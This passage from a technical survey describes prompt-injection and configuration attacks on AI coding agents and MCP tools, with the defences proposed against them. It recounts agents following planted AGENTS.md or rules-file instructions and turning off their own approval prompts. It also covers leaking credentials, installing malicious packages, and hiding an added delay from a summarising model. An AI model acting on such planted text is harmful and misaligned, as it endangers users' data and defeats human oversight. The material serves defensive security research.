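| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 36.4% | 27.1% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.8% | 36.5% | 71.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 45.2% | 41.3% | 92.2% |

MiniMax-M2.7 completed the most tasks and leaked the most, but GPT-5.2 completed the second most and leaked the least, so a model can complete many tasks without leaking more than the others.

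The route the data took affected leakage more than the choice of model did. GPT-5.4 leaked credentials in 74.4% of runs that moved information from a browser to local storage, 28.2% of those that exported from a database and 2.6% of those that turned files into a document. It never leaked credentials that were only near the material for the task. Li and colleagues suggest that browser pages are worse because they arrive as raw text. An agent can skip the password column in a database, but on a web page it has to find and remove each password.

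Adding instructions to the prompt, tested in one version of the workspace, worked much better for some models than for others. A general privacy reminder barely helped, lowering GPT-5.4's leaks from 24.3% to 19.6% and leaving DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 47.2%. Detailed rules with examples brought GPT-5.4 down to 1.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 12.0%, but MiniMax-M2.7 still leaked in 26.9% of runs.

A guard outside the model does not depend on the model following instructions. In a small trial on the browser tasks, Li and colleagues placed one between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and its tools, where it blocked writes that contained marked credentials. Across 39 pairs of runs, 79.5% leaked without the guard and 51.3% still leaked with it. The agent completed about as many tasks either way.

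The benchmark counts some events as boundary crossings that others might not, such as copying a password from one folder to another through the same file server. It also misses a good deal because it looks for exact strings, so it would not detect a credential that the agent had encoded or paraphrased. The researchers invented the tasks, and each model ran each combination of task and workspace once. The exact percentages may not carry over to a real office, but the mechanism probably does, because it requires only permission to read in one place and write in another, which almost every useful agent has. Checking each tool call separately would not catch it, since each call is acceptable on its own.

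### What the current specification requires

The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. In the specification, "MUST" in capitals marks a binding rule and "SHOULD" a recommendation. Most of what would protect a user from the attacks above is a recommendation, or is missing:

| Subject | Binding rule | Recommended or left open |
|---|---|---|
| List of tools | The server may change the list over time, but may not vary it from one connection to another | The server should announce changes, but the client need not ask the user for approval again |
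| Hints about a tool's behaviour | The client must distrust them unless it trusts the server | How the client decides which servers to trust |
| Tool calls | The server must validate the arguments, control access and limit how often clients call | The client should show the user the arguments and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations |
| Results | The server must "sanitize" them and keep to any schema it has declared | The client should validate results before the model gets them |

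The rule about connections is new, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists it together with the removal of sessions from the protocol. The rule makes an honest server's tool list easier to compare over time. A hostile server can break the rule, and a client that never stores the old list will not detect this.

Servers are required to sanitise results, but it is hard to see how Sentry's server could do so. It would have to remove instructions from an error report while keeping the useful advice. Unlike removing dangerous characters from a web form, which is well understood, this requires the same judgement that the model lacks.

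A July 2026 draft of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) overview states that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". This sentence is not binding, because the specification treats "must" as a requirement only when it is capitalised. The detailed page on tools recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse a call. According to the overview, MCP also "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

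Starting a local server is the exception. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance requires any client with one-click installation to show the exact command in full, warn that it runs code and get the user's approval. It recommends a sandbox but does not require one. The guidance discusses stolen tokens, forged web addresses and several other attacks at length, but has no section on hostile or altered tool descriptions.

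The specification also leaves it to the client to distinguish between tools from different servers. If two servers each offer a tool called "search", the client should add something to the names to tell them apart. It should not rely on the name a server gives itself, since another server can use the same one. These measures would not have stopped Invariant's shadowing attack, where the two tools had different names and the harm came from what one tool's description claimed about the other.

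The hints in the table are the nearest thing MCP has to a security label. A server can use them to mark a tool as read-only, for example, or as reaching outside a closed system. When the maintainers first discussed these hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. In March 2026, the maintainers acknowledged that a server can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files anyway, and that a hint about one tool cannot account for the others in the same session (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They advised developers to use hints to improve the interface and to rely on network controls and sandboxes for guarantees. They also wrote that, in practice, most clients treat installing a server as proof that the user trusts it.

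GitHub and OpenAI have proposed labels for trust and sensitivity. These might let a client detect that a session has taken in untrusted text and apply stricter rules from then on. The proposal was still a draft in March and under discussion in July. The next version of the specification is due on 30 March 2027.

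## Instruction files, settings and memory, 2025 to 2026

An agent can also pick up a stranger's instructions from the folder it works in, even without a tool server. Instruction and settings files usually sit next to the project's code, so anyone who downloads the code also gets them.

### How an agent finds its instruction files

Products differ in how they look for instruction files. Codex reads them before it does any work, and if it cannot tell where the project begins, it checks the folder in which the user started it, according to a summary of OpenAI's documentation in David's *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026). Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md. Since September 2026 it has read AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026). Microsoft's VS Code editor adds a project's AGENTS.md to every chat request by default, according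 to Prompt Security's *When your repo starts talking*.

Instructions loaded this way tend to stay in the agent's context. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026) notes that Codex keeps the text of AGENTS.md even when it summarises a long conversation to save space. Hostile instructions in that file therefore remain intact, whereas the summary may reduce a hostile web page to half a sentence.

The file's author may be the developer, a colleague, the publisher of a downloaded project or a contributor whose change the owner accepted. The AGENTS.md format doesn't help to tell these cases apart. Prompt Security notes that the format has no security model and doesn't separate documentation from privileged instructions.

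In July 2026, Waizman reported in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md* that Codex's non-interactive mode, which runs jobs unattended, carried out instructions in a project's AGENTS.md before starting on the user's request. Waizman compares Codex's trust in this file to programmers' trust in a Makefile, a file that tells a computer how to build a program. But programmers know that a Makefile runs commands, while many would take an AGENTS.md for documentation.

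### Rules that reviewers could not see

The security company Pillar demonstrated an early attack through instruction files in March 2025. Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, calls it the Rules File Backdoor, after the "rules files" that guide these two products. The attack uses Unicode characters that are invisible in an editor but still reach the model.

Pillar's researchers used hidden characters to put instructions in a rules file that looked like harmless advice, then asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page. The agent added a script from an attacker-controlled site to the page and did not mention it in its reply. The researchers showed the same attack on GitHub Copilot. GitHub's page for reviewing proposed changes did not display the hidden characters, so a maintainer could have read the file carefully and still approved it. Every colleague's agent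 would then load the file in every session, and copies of the project would often include it.

Cursor replied that the risk was the users' responsibility, and did not change its position after Pillar sent more evidence. GitHub replied that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. Holding users responsible is reasonable for the web page, where anyone could read the script, but not for the rules file, where the instructions were hidden. On 1 May 2025, GitHub began showing a warning on its site when a file contains hidden Unicode text.

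Pillar sells protection for AI systems and reports no success rates. The warning should also make this particular disguise less useful, but it does nothing about a visible hostile instruction in the middle of a long file that nobody reads.

### An agent that could switch off its own prompts

An attacker who could put text into GitHub Copilot's context could use it to change the harness's settings. *GitHub Copilot*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes how Copilot's agent in VS Code could write files in the project folder without approval, with its edits saved to disk immediately. These files included the project's settings file, where one option turned off all of Copilot's approval prompts.

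In the demonstration, the hostile instruction was in a source file that the developer asked Copilot about. Copilot changed the option and then ran a command without asking for approval. The instruction could also have come from a web page or a tool result. The Cursor flaw CVE-2025-54135 also began with an agent's unapproved edit to a settings file, but that edit started a new program rather than removing the approval check, as Copilot's did.

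The blogger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and at least one other researcher reported it separately. Microsoft was already tracking the problem and fixed it in its August updates as CVE-2025-53773. GCVE's public record, *CVE-2025-53773*, lists Visual Studio 2022 versions from 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12 as affected.

The blog Embrace The Red recommends that a person approve an agent's edits before they are written to disk. Approving every edit would be tiresome in a product used mainly to edit files. Protecting only the settings files would be less trouble, but the harness would need a complete list of them. The blogger found other such files that Copilot could write to, including lists of automated tasks. Developers who use several agents also often keep all the agents' settings in the same folder, so one agent could loosen another's permissions.

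### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

Between July and October 2025, researchers at the security company Check Point reported three flaws in Claude Code that, unlike the attack on Copilot, did not depend on the model following an instruction. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) explain in *Caught in the Hook* that Claude Code reads a settings file from the project folder so that a team can share its configuration. Anyone who could change the project could also change that file, and the only protection was the workspace-trust dialog.

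| Flaw | What a project's settings could do | Reported | Fixed | The fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks (no CVE number) | Run commands as soon as the user accepted the dialog, without a further prompt | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | A clearer warning in the dialog |
| CVE-2025-59536 | Start programs before the user had accepted the dialog | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | Tool servers cannot start before the user approves them |
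| CVE-2026-21852 | Send the user's access key to another server before the user had accepted the dialog | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | No requests to the model's server before the user accepts |

Hooks are commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments, for example to tidy the code after each edit. The old dialog mentioned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so the researchers expected a second prompt before any command ran, but none appeared. The fix added detail to the dialog about what users were accepting, which helps users who read it.

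For the second flaw, the researchers combined two files from the same project. One listed a tool server and the command to start it, and the other contained a setting that approved the project's tool servers in advance. A stranger could therefore supply both the command and its approval. In the test, the command opened a calculator while the dialog was still unanswered. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), lists 1.0.111 as the first safe version.

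The third flaw involved the address to which Claude Code sends its requests, the same kind of setting as in Ark's config.json. A project could change the address, and Claude Code sent several requests, each with the user's access key, before the user had answered the dialog. A thief could use the key to run up bills and to read or delete files that the user's colleagues had stored in their shared workspace on Anthropic's platform. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) lists version 2.0.65 as the fix.

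A less obvious case of the same mistake was reported in November 2025. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) records that Claude Code could run a project's code before the dialog through Yarn, a program that installs JavaScript packages. Checking Yarn's version number was enough to run the code, because Yarn first applied the configuration it found in the folder. A harness that ignores its own settings until the user agrees can still start another program that applies its configuration immediately.

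Attackers use configuration files of this kind. Google Cloud describes a task file in a folder named "coding-challenge". An editor reads the file when someone opens the project, which leads to the download and execution of outside code. Antivirus engines missed the file for several days. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, confirmed it was malicious, and Google linked it to a group it was already tracking. The folder's name suggests the targets were programmers applying for jobs, who would have had a good reason to open a stranger's project and click through a warning.

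### An instruction file written during the build

A developer who inspects every file in a project before starting the agent can still miss a hostile one, because it may not exist yet. *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an experiment on Codex in which a security team at NVIDIA showed this. The team wrote a program that printed "Hello, World!" and had one dependency, a library the team had made malicious. Codex worked in an isolated environment, with the agent's internet access off. The developer asked it to change the greeting.

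Codex built the program, and the build ran the library's code. The library checked whether it was running in Codex's environment and, because it was, wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project. On an ordinary computer it would have done nothing unusual. The file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program, not to mention it, and to put this above anything the user had asked for. Codex took the file for the project's own guidance and added the delay. The code that NVIDIA published still has the old greeting, so the agent seems to have dropped the developer's request.

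Codex then submitted its work as a pull request, a proposed change for others to review, and a second model summarised it. Codex had used a code comment to ask AI summarisers not to mention the delay, and the summary did not mention it. Text from a package had entered the project's configuration, then Codex's context, and then the context of the second model, which had never read the hostile file.

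NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked what the attack added beyond an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether a reviewer would notice the delay in the code. On 19 August it concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment", since a library that can write AGENTS.md is already running the attacker's code.

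OpenAI's argument is strong, because the library could have edited the program's source directly, without any agent. But the library's author would have had to choose the edit in advance, perhaps without having seen the program, and the edit would have appeared in the pull request unexplained. An agent can adapt the change to whatever program it finds and also write the explanation. During the exchange with OpenAI, NVIDIA made a similar point about attacks that use AI to adapt and about the limits of checking changes by hand.

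The summary matters most because a second model that describes the first one's work is not an independent check if both read the same text. The experiment tested a single scenario and reported no success rate, so it does not show how often such a comment would mislead a summariser. NVIDIA advises teams to pin dependencies to exact versions and restrict who and what may write to instruction files.

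### Text that comes back with more authority

Codex followed the instructions in NVIDIA's file within minutes. In other cases the text takes effect in a later session, because many agents save notes, memories and task lists to disk and reload them automatically. Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that an injection saved to a chatbot's memory could take effect after a reset.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) examines how saved text can spread an attack between agents in three open-source frameworks, which it leaves unnamed while the maintainers work on repairs. All three frameworks save files between sessions and connect to chat services such as Slack. Zha and Wang traced their source code and found 31 places from which saved text could return to the model, 26 in the user message and 5 in the system prompt. They then sent one hostile message from an account without special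 rights. In each framework, the agent saved text from the message to a file, reloaded the file on its normal schedule and passed the text on, infecting a chain of three agents without any further human action. A chain also crossed from one framework to another.

The danger lies in the order of events:

*W*(*f*) ≺ *R*(*f*) ≺ *A*

Here *W*(*f*) means writing hostile text to a file *f*, *R*(*f*) means later reading that file into the model's context, *A* is a risky action such as sending a message or changing a setting, and ≺ means "comes before". Each step is normal for an agent, so checking permissions one step at a time does not help much. In one framework, Zha and Wang found that the text still survived on disk when they turned off messaging, and still spread when they turned off file writing. Turning off both stopped the attack but also disabled most of what people use such an agent for.

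Saving text to a file and loading it later also changes its authority. A stranger's chat message should carry little weight, but if the harness later loads the saved version into the user message, the model sees it where the user's own instructions appear. Zha and Wang found that models obeyed text loaded there more often than text loaded into the system prompt, although the instruction hierarchy of Wallace and colleagues ranks the system prompt higher. Zha and Wang suggest that models treat the user message as an order and the system prompt as background, and that the user message benefits from coming last. They report the difference only as "high" against "lower", and they tested two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, both of which complied every time. This is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, but text can take this route through the files whichever model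 is used.

Their defence attaches a label to saved data and has four parts:

- The harness seals the main configuration files so that the agent cannot change them while it runs.
- It refuses to load a file containing text from an untrusted source as long as the agent is able to take risky actions.
- Long-term memory accepts only entries in a fixed format that pass a check, and no free prose.
- After the agent has read something from outside, it loses the right to take risky actions until something other than the model clears it.

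Zha and Wang prove that under these rules the sequence above cannot complete. If hostile text is already in a file, the harness refuses to load it. If it arrives from outside, the agent can read it but cannot save it where it would load again, or send it on. The proof assumes that the harness sees every read, never loses a label and treats everything the model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted.

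This is close to Biba's low-water mark, and it probably has the same drawback. The researchers write that the defence blocked all their attacks in one framework without disturbing ordinary work, but they give no figures for completed tasks. They define sending a message to an outside system as a risky action, so an agent in a busy channel would probably need someone to clear it repeatedly.

### How common risky settings are

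Demonstrations don't show how many projects contain settings that an attacker could use. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) report on 3,171 public GitHub projects they scanned in September 2026. Of these, 2,660 were "setups", their term for projects that combine at least two kinds of component, such as skills and tool-server entries. The other 511 were collections of skills. A program searched for settings that don't fix a tool's version or that grant broad rights in advance.

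| Setting | Setups affected | Share of all setups | Share of setups with this kind of component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-server package without a fixed version | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| Broad permission to run commands | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% |
| Skill that approves broad use of tools in advance | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| At least one of the three | 409 | 15.4% | |

An entry that doesn't pin a version has the gap that Cursor's fix for CVE-2025-54136 left open. A broad permission might let the agent run any Python program without asking, and such a program can do nearly anything the user can.

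These are weaknesses rather than attacks, and some may be deliberate. The study records what the files declare, but whether a declaration has any effect depends on the agent that reads it and on the user's other settings. For example, Kapner and colleagues initially counted broad permissions for a file-search command that can launch other programs, and a second program written to check the first gave the same result. They removed 62 findings after reading in Claude Code's documentation that using the command to launch other programs is excluded from automatic approval.

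The sample also over-represents projects that advertise their agent tools, so 15.4% is not an estimate for GitHub as a whole. The researchers left out 1,633 projects whose only component was an instruction file. Their scan can find a missing version number, but judging whether a paragraph in AGENTS.md is good advice or an attack requires interpreting what it means, and nobody has a comparable count of malicious instructions.

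### A planted file in a Downloads folder

On 22 October 2026, Forever Security reported in *Markdown Is the New Executable* that its monitoring software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a known malicious package. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the user's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, and nobody knew how it had got there.

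Forever Security suspects that the customer's file came from a web page, though this remains unknown. A web page can save a file to the Downloads folder, under any name, without the user clicking anything. Operating systems won't run a downloaded program until the user approves it, but they don't apply this rule to text files, and for a long time there was no reason to. David reports that journalists at BleepingComputer tried a demonstration page and received a harmless AGENTS.md file. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved such files without asking but showed a notification, while Brave asked first.

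The user still has to start an agent in that folder. People do this to sort their downloads, for instance, and Forever Security says about half of its customers run an agent there. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a folder it trusts, but it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there, according to Markovic (2026), *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*. In the researchers' tests of the planted file, Codex changed its own settings and installed the package in more than 90% of attempts, though most attempts used a harmless stand-in for the package. The changed settings apply to the whole computer, so the attacker's command would run in every later Codex session, in any project.

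Claude Code was more resistant. For that test the researchers wrote their own CLAUDE.md with instructions to redirect the agent's requests to a server they controlled. Claude Code complied about half the time, exposing the user's login token. The outcome was nearly the same as that of CVE-2026-21852, which Anthropic had fixed ten months earlier by making the harness wait for the user's consent. In this test, the model itself changed the setting, as the instruction file directed.

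These percentages come from a company that sells monitoring for agents, as KIberblick notes. It is also unclear how much damage the original attack would have done. David reports that the package belongs to a campaign against Windows computers, but the planted file relied on a macOS program.

A harness could ask for approval again whenever an instruction file appears or changes, much as Cursor's fix for CVE-2025-54136 tied approval to the contents of an entry. Teams that edit their instruction files every week would see more prompts. Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as intended. But the user approved the Downloads folder before the hostile file was in it, so that approval shouldn't cover the file.

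## Designs that track where data came from, 2025 to 2026

Training can make a model less likely to follow hostile text, but no training method guarantees that it won't. The designs in this section assume that the model will sometimes follow such text, so an ordinary program outside the model decides whether to allow each action. The program records where each piece of data came from and applies fixed rules to that record, without judging whether the text is hostile.

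In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) explain why the model should not decide whether to share private data. They studied assistants that hold someone's private records and have rules in their prompt about sharing them. If the model applies those rules in a conversation that the attacker is also writing in, "the enforcement mechanism and the attack surface coincide". In one attack, the attacker asked no questions but shared a document with a blank section for the assistant to fill in. The model did not treat the document as a request for information, so the assistant never started its consent procedure. In one comparison, checking every write and share call outside the conversation cut this attack's leak rate from 52.2% to 0.5%.

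### Three capabilities that are dangerous together

Willison (June 2025) pointed out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent can leak its user's data if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Text in the untrusted content can direct the agent to collect the data and send it. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

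EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Labs disclosed the same month, combined all three. Copilot could search a company's files and messages, and it also read emails from strangers. Instructions in such an email could take effect when an employee later asked Copilot about a related subject. Copilot then put private data into the web address of an image, and the employee's browser sent the data out of the company when it loaded the image, without the employee clicking on anything. Copilot needed no tool for sending messages, so a developer who checked only its list of tools could have missed the third capability.

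Meta turned the idea into a design rule, the "Agents Rule of Two", at the end of October 2025, and Willison covered it in the series *Prompt injection* a few days later. The rule says that an agent working unsupervised should have at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should have a person approve its actions, or some equally reliable check. Including changes as well as communication is an improvement, because an attacker may want to delete files rather than steal them. But an agent with only two of the properties can still do this kind of damage. For example, one that reads strangers' text and can edit a website can wreck the site even if it has no access to private data.

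Most coding agents, including the one that repaired the online shop's catalogue, have all three properties. By September 2026, Willison's blog had 30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta".

A harness can enforce a rule of this kind by recording what the agent has already done. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a service outside the model that blocks prohibited combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an external message. Muruaga tested it by inserting the attacker's tool call into each run after the first legitimate one, rather than relying on the model to fall for an injection. On AgentDojo, data theft succeeded in 75 to 100% of cases without the service, depending on the environment, and in none with it. The service also reduced the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points in the two settings tested.

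Rules that forbid combinations of actions can also block harmless ones. For example, once an agent has read a confidential document, it cannot send any external message, even one unrelated to the document. A more precise rule has to track the data itself.

### CaMeL: a planner that never reads the data

The best-known design of this kind goes back to Willison (2023), *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. One model plans and uses tools but never receives untrusted text. A second, quarantined model with no tools processes that text. An ordinary program passes results between them as named variables, so the first model can request a summary and have it sent without receiving its contents.

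This keeps hostile text away from the plan but not from the data the plan uses. Suppose the planner asks the quarantined model to find Bob's address in a message. An attacker who has written in the same message may get the quarantined model to return a different address, and the plan, though sound, then sends Bob's mail to the attacker.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in March 2025, addresses this by labelling every value. Willison had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection in two and a half years, and considered CaMeL an exception (Willison (2025), *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, who built on CaMeL's code, describe how it works:

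1. The planner receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program determines which tools to call, in what order and under what conditions.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When a tool returns data, the interpreter stores it in a variable whose contents the planner does not see.
3. If the program needs something from free text, such as an address, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value in a prescribed format.
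4. The interpreter attaches two labels to each value, one for its sources and one for who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their labels. If the check fails, the interpreter can block the call or, as TechSpot notes, ask the user to confirm it.

Hostile text can therefore change what a variable contains, but it cannot add a step to the program.

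The protection is expensive. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *ATrust*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated workplaces, with five models. The figures are averages over its four environments, with task completion measured when nobody attacks:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.6% | 32.2% | 44.3% | 0.0% |
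| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 33.9% | 46.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7% | 36.7% | 10.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 73.0% | 52.0% | 51.2% | 0.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 90.1% | 43.5% | 8.3% | 0.0% |

When Zhang and Lu tested CaMeL as a competitor to their own design, almost no attacks succeeded, but the agents completed 21 to 47 percentage points fewer tasks. Other researchers have measured smaller losses. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on industrial maintenance tasks. Task completion fell by 21.6 points on average across five models and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

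Peters-Gill and colleagues had first added the exact format of the results to every tool description. CaMeL's planner needs this information because it has to write code for data it will never see, whereas an ordinary agent can work out a result's structure by looking at it. MCP does not require tool servers to declare the format of their results, so some of CaMeL's difficulty comes from missing documentation.

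### FIDES: labels without a fixed plan

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which also labels data. The model chooses its next step after each result, as in an ordinary agent, so it does not need a complete plan at the start. If a tool result is less trusted than the current context, the harness stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model may open the variable, but the whole context then takes on the variable's label, and the harness refuses sensitive actions from then on.

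The team tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. For comparison, they added the same labels and checks to an ordinary agent that reads everything:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

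The middle column shows the problem with Biba's low-water mark. Once the ordinary agent reads one untrusted message, it can do little else. FIDES recovers some of the lost tasks by keeping the message out of the context. It did worse than the ordinary agent on travel, where the policies allowed many of the tools even after the agent had read untrusted text, so the ordinary agent lost few tasks. GPT-4o also often mishandled FIDES's variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, completed 68% of the travel tasks with FIDES.

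With the checks on, no attack succeeded, compared with 152 successes against the unprotected agent. This result somewhat overstates how well the checks would protect a real agent, because Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, and people who deploy real agents don't have a list of the attacks in advance.

### The rule, with an example

CaMeL and FIDES differ a good deal in engineering but rely on much the same rule. Using Biba's notation, let *il* be the integrity level of a piece of data. A value *v* computed from sources *s*₁ to *s*ₙ gets the lowest level among them:

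*il*(*v*) = min( *il*(*s*₁), …, *il*(*s*ₙ) )

The harness runs a call to a tool *t* only if two conditions hold:

*il*(*d*) ≥ *r*₀(*t*), and *il*(*a*ᵢ) ≥ *r*ᵢ(*t*) for every argument *a*ᵢ

Here *d* is the decision to make the call, and its sources include everything the model had read when it decided. The levels *r*₀ and *r*ᵢ come from a policy that somebody has to write for each tool.

A similar rule for confidentiality uses sets of readers. If Ana, Ben and Caro may read one document and Ben, Caro and Dev may read another, only Ben and Caro may read a summary of both. The harness sends the summary only if every recipient is in that set.

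Suppose the developer of the online shop asks an agent to email Dana a summary of the customer's issue, and gives Dana's address. The policy requires high integrity for the decision to send and for the recipient, but accepts low integrity for the body:

| Part of the call | Source | Level | Level required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to send an email | The developer's request | High | High |
| Recipient | The developer's request | High | High |
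| Body | The customer's issue, summarised by an isolated model | Low | Low |

The harness sends the email. If the customer had hidden an instruction in the issue to send the summary elsewhere, a different address might have appeared in the body, but the email would still have gone to Dana. If the agent had taken the recipient from the issue, the recipient's level would have been low and the harness would have refused the call.

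The customer can still influence what Dana reads. For example, Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile email could make the isolated model produce an empty summary. If Dana has an agent too, it must again treat the body as untrusted.

The customer may also influence choices that the plan leaves open. Suppose the plan sends urgent issues to Dana and all others to a support address. The developer supplied both addresses, but the customer's message determines which one the agent uses. CaMeL allows this because both options were already in the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call it branch steering. They also report that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes labels a value trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it. This mislabeling is an implementation flaw and can probably be fixed. FIDES does not try to prevent such indirect influence, because a rule strict enough to do so would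 forbid most useful work.

### An address from an instruction file

The example worked because the developer typed Dana's address. Developers are often lazier than that. Suppose the request is to email the summary to "the project's maintainer", whose address is in AGENTS.md. A dependency wrote this AGENTS.md during the build, as in NVIDIA's experiment with Codex, and the address belongs to an attacker. What happens now depends on how the harness labels the file:

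| Label on AGENTS.md | Level of the recipient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted, as part of the agent's configuration | High | The email goes to the attacker |
| Untrusted, like any other text in the folder | Low | The harness refuses, even if a colleague wrote the file and the address is right |
| The level of whoever or whatever last wrote the file | Low after the build, high after a reviewed change | The harness refuses the attacker's address and accepts a colleague's |

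In the first row, no check fails and the harness takes the minimum correctly, but one of the input levels was wrong. The damage could be greater in CaMeL, because a harness that copies AGENTS.md into the planner's prompt lets the file's author influence the whole program, not just one address.

The third option is preferable but hard to build, because the harness would have to know who wrote every file, including files written by programs that the agent only started. The formal model behind FIDES can represent this, since it gives anything a tool may write to a label that combines the labels of everything the tool may read. But a build runs outside code that can write to any file in the project, so applying the rule strictly would make the whole project untrusted after every build. Fewer files could be labeled untrusted if a sandbox kept the build from writing to instruction files.

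Costa and colleagues assume that the agent's configuration, including its system messages and tool descriptions, is trusted. CaMeL's planner also reads tool descriptions as trusted text, and Nikolaou and colleagues keep CaMeL's assumptions. Zhang and Lu assume that the tools and the companies providing them are benign, and Shim and colleagues exclude hostile tool descriptions from their study. A description like the one Invariant Labs attached to its addition tool would therefore reach the planner as trusted text, and none of these researchers claim that their designs would stop it.

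These assumptions are reasonable for a paper about hostile emails. Under these assumptions, a proof of security for such a design covers hostile context but gives little assurance against hostile configuration, skills or tool definitions.

### Labels lost between agents

Even untrusted data that is correctly labelled at first can lose its label as it moves through a system. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL: one coordinated the work, one searched a database and one sent messages. The user wanted the system to summarize some job applications and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

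The first two agents treated the database's contents as untrusted, and their plans did not change. But the coordinator wrote the summary into its message to the third agent, which treated the coordinator as its user. The third agent's planner therefore took the planted instruction as part of a trusted request and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker, even though all three agents had followed their rules. The researchers call this boundary laundering, and prove that it is possible in any such hierarchy of agents where a tool returns untrusted data and agents can pass results on in their instructions.

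Their remedy splits each message between agents into two parts, one for instructions and one for data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the two-part messages.

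Most of the 12.9% came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without a defence, 1.5% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5, so CaMeL had almost no successful attacks to prevent in the strongest models on this benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as immunity, because AgentDojo's attacks do not adapt to the target model.

### Which source may fill which field

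Two designs from 2026 focus more on skills, tool definitions and project files. Both allow a source to have different levels of trust for different purposes.

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) distinguishes four sources of context: the user's request, workflow instructions such as skills, tool schemas, and whatever the agent encounters while working. Each field of an action belongs to exactly one source. In the paper's example, a user wants tables extracted from two PDFs and one issue created in a named GitHub repository. The PDFs may supply the text of the issue, the skill may determine the order of the steps, and only the user may name the repository. The permission covers one issue and expires after use. If hidden text in a PDF names another repository, the checker blocks the action because it finds no matching words in the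 user's request.

This approach suits skills better than a single scale of trust does, because a skill can direct the agent's work without deciding where the results go. In the example of the maintainer's address, the recipient would have to come from the developer's request. An address from AGENTS.md would fail the check no matter who wrote the file, so the developer would have to look up the address.

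Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-related events from four benchmarks, and their checker accepted no unsafe ones. When they merged the four sources into a single trusted context, it wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events that it should have refused, or 94%. Keeping the sources separate clearly prevents these errors, at least on recorded events. They have not measured how the system performs against live attacks, or against attackers who try to fool the labelling. Skills share a source with the system's own policy, so a hostile skill could still suggest any steps that the user's permission covers.

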